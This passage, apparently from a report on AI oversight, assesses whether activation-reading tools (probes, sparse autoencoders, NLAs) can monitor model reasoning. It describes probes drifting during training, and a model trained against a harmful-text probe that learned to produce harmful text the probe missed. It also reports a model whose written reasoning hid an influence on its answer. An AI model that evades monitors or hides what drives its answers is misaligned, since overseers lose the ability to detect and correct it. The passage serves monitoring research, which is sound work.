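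The two results concern different models, concepts and training runs, so they don't contradict each other. GRPO may shift concepts related to the skill it trains, such as reasoning, more than unrelated ones. Drift also varied by layer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked a fixed set of features through training and found nearly five times as much drift at layer 27 as at layer 6. Of all the features active before or after training, 71.6 percent were active both times. If the same number of features were active before and after, about 83 percent of the original ones remained in use.

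Drift can be much worse when training pushes against the probe itself. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a model trained against a fixed probe for harmful text eventually produced harmful text that the probe never flagged. The harmful and harmless activations were still separate, but both had shifted to the harmless side of the probe's threshold. When the researchers kept refitting probes to match the changing model, the probes' directions turned by up to about 90 degrees. Anthropic avoids this particular pressure by not rewarding models for low probe scores.

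Refitting is the obvious remedy for ordinary drift, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) suggests it may have to be frequent. Probes in that study fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of further training, though this doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have the same effect. Refitting also needs new labelled examples, which are easy to get for harmful text but much harder to get for an intention the model never writes down. Recomputing directions taken from pairs of prompts takes little work, provided the model still understands the prompts as people do, and a model that writes "watchers" for graders probably still understands "graded".

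Reinforcement learning might also create a concept that people have no word for. Nobody could label examples of it to train a probe. A sparse autoencoder might isolate it as a feature that nobody can name, and an NLA would have to describe it in words meant for other things. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about how common such concepts will be and how much they will matter. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that today's human-interpretable representations may not last.

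### What would count as success

A convincing tool would make checkable predictions about things the text doesn't reveal. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by adding 340 and 68, without writing down either number. A successful tool would find both numbers in the activations before the model answers. If researchers changed the 68 to 78 inside the network, the answer should change from 408 to 418. The rabbit experiment is a simple version of this test, but it involved a single planned word, and the edit failed about half the time.

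A natural way to test whether a tool that reads activations helps with monitoring is to use cases where the written reasoning is known to mislead. In OpenAI's health questions, for example, a patient's opinion could sway Astra's answer without its reasoning showing the influence. The tool should help a monitor detect that influence without raising many more false alarms, and it should still work after further reinforcement learning.

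Most of the evidence from Claude falls short of this standard because nobody knows what the model was representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer by testing NLAs on a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned, so the right answer was known. Automated investigators with NLAs found the root cause more often than those using other methods, sometimes without seeing the training data. But finding one persistent flaw over a whole investigation is easier than catching a single hidden decision as it happens.

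Long unwritten reasoning would be even harder to read. If a tool read each step correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all of a 20-step argument right only 12 percent of the time. NLAs have another problem with models like Coconut, which pass hidden states forward instead of words. An NLA is first trained on summaries of the text so far, and hidden steps add no new text to summarise.

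Taylor and colleagues consider tools that read activations a promising fallback, but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Some companies have begun to use simple probes in their products. More advanced methods are experimental, and for now they are most useful for suggesting what an investigator should check next.
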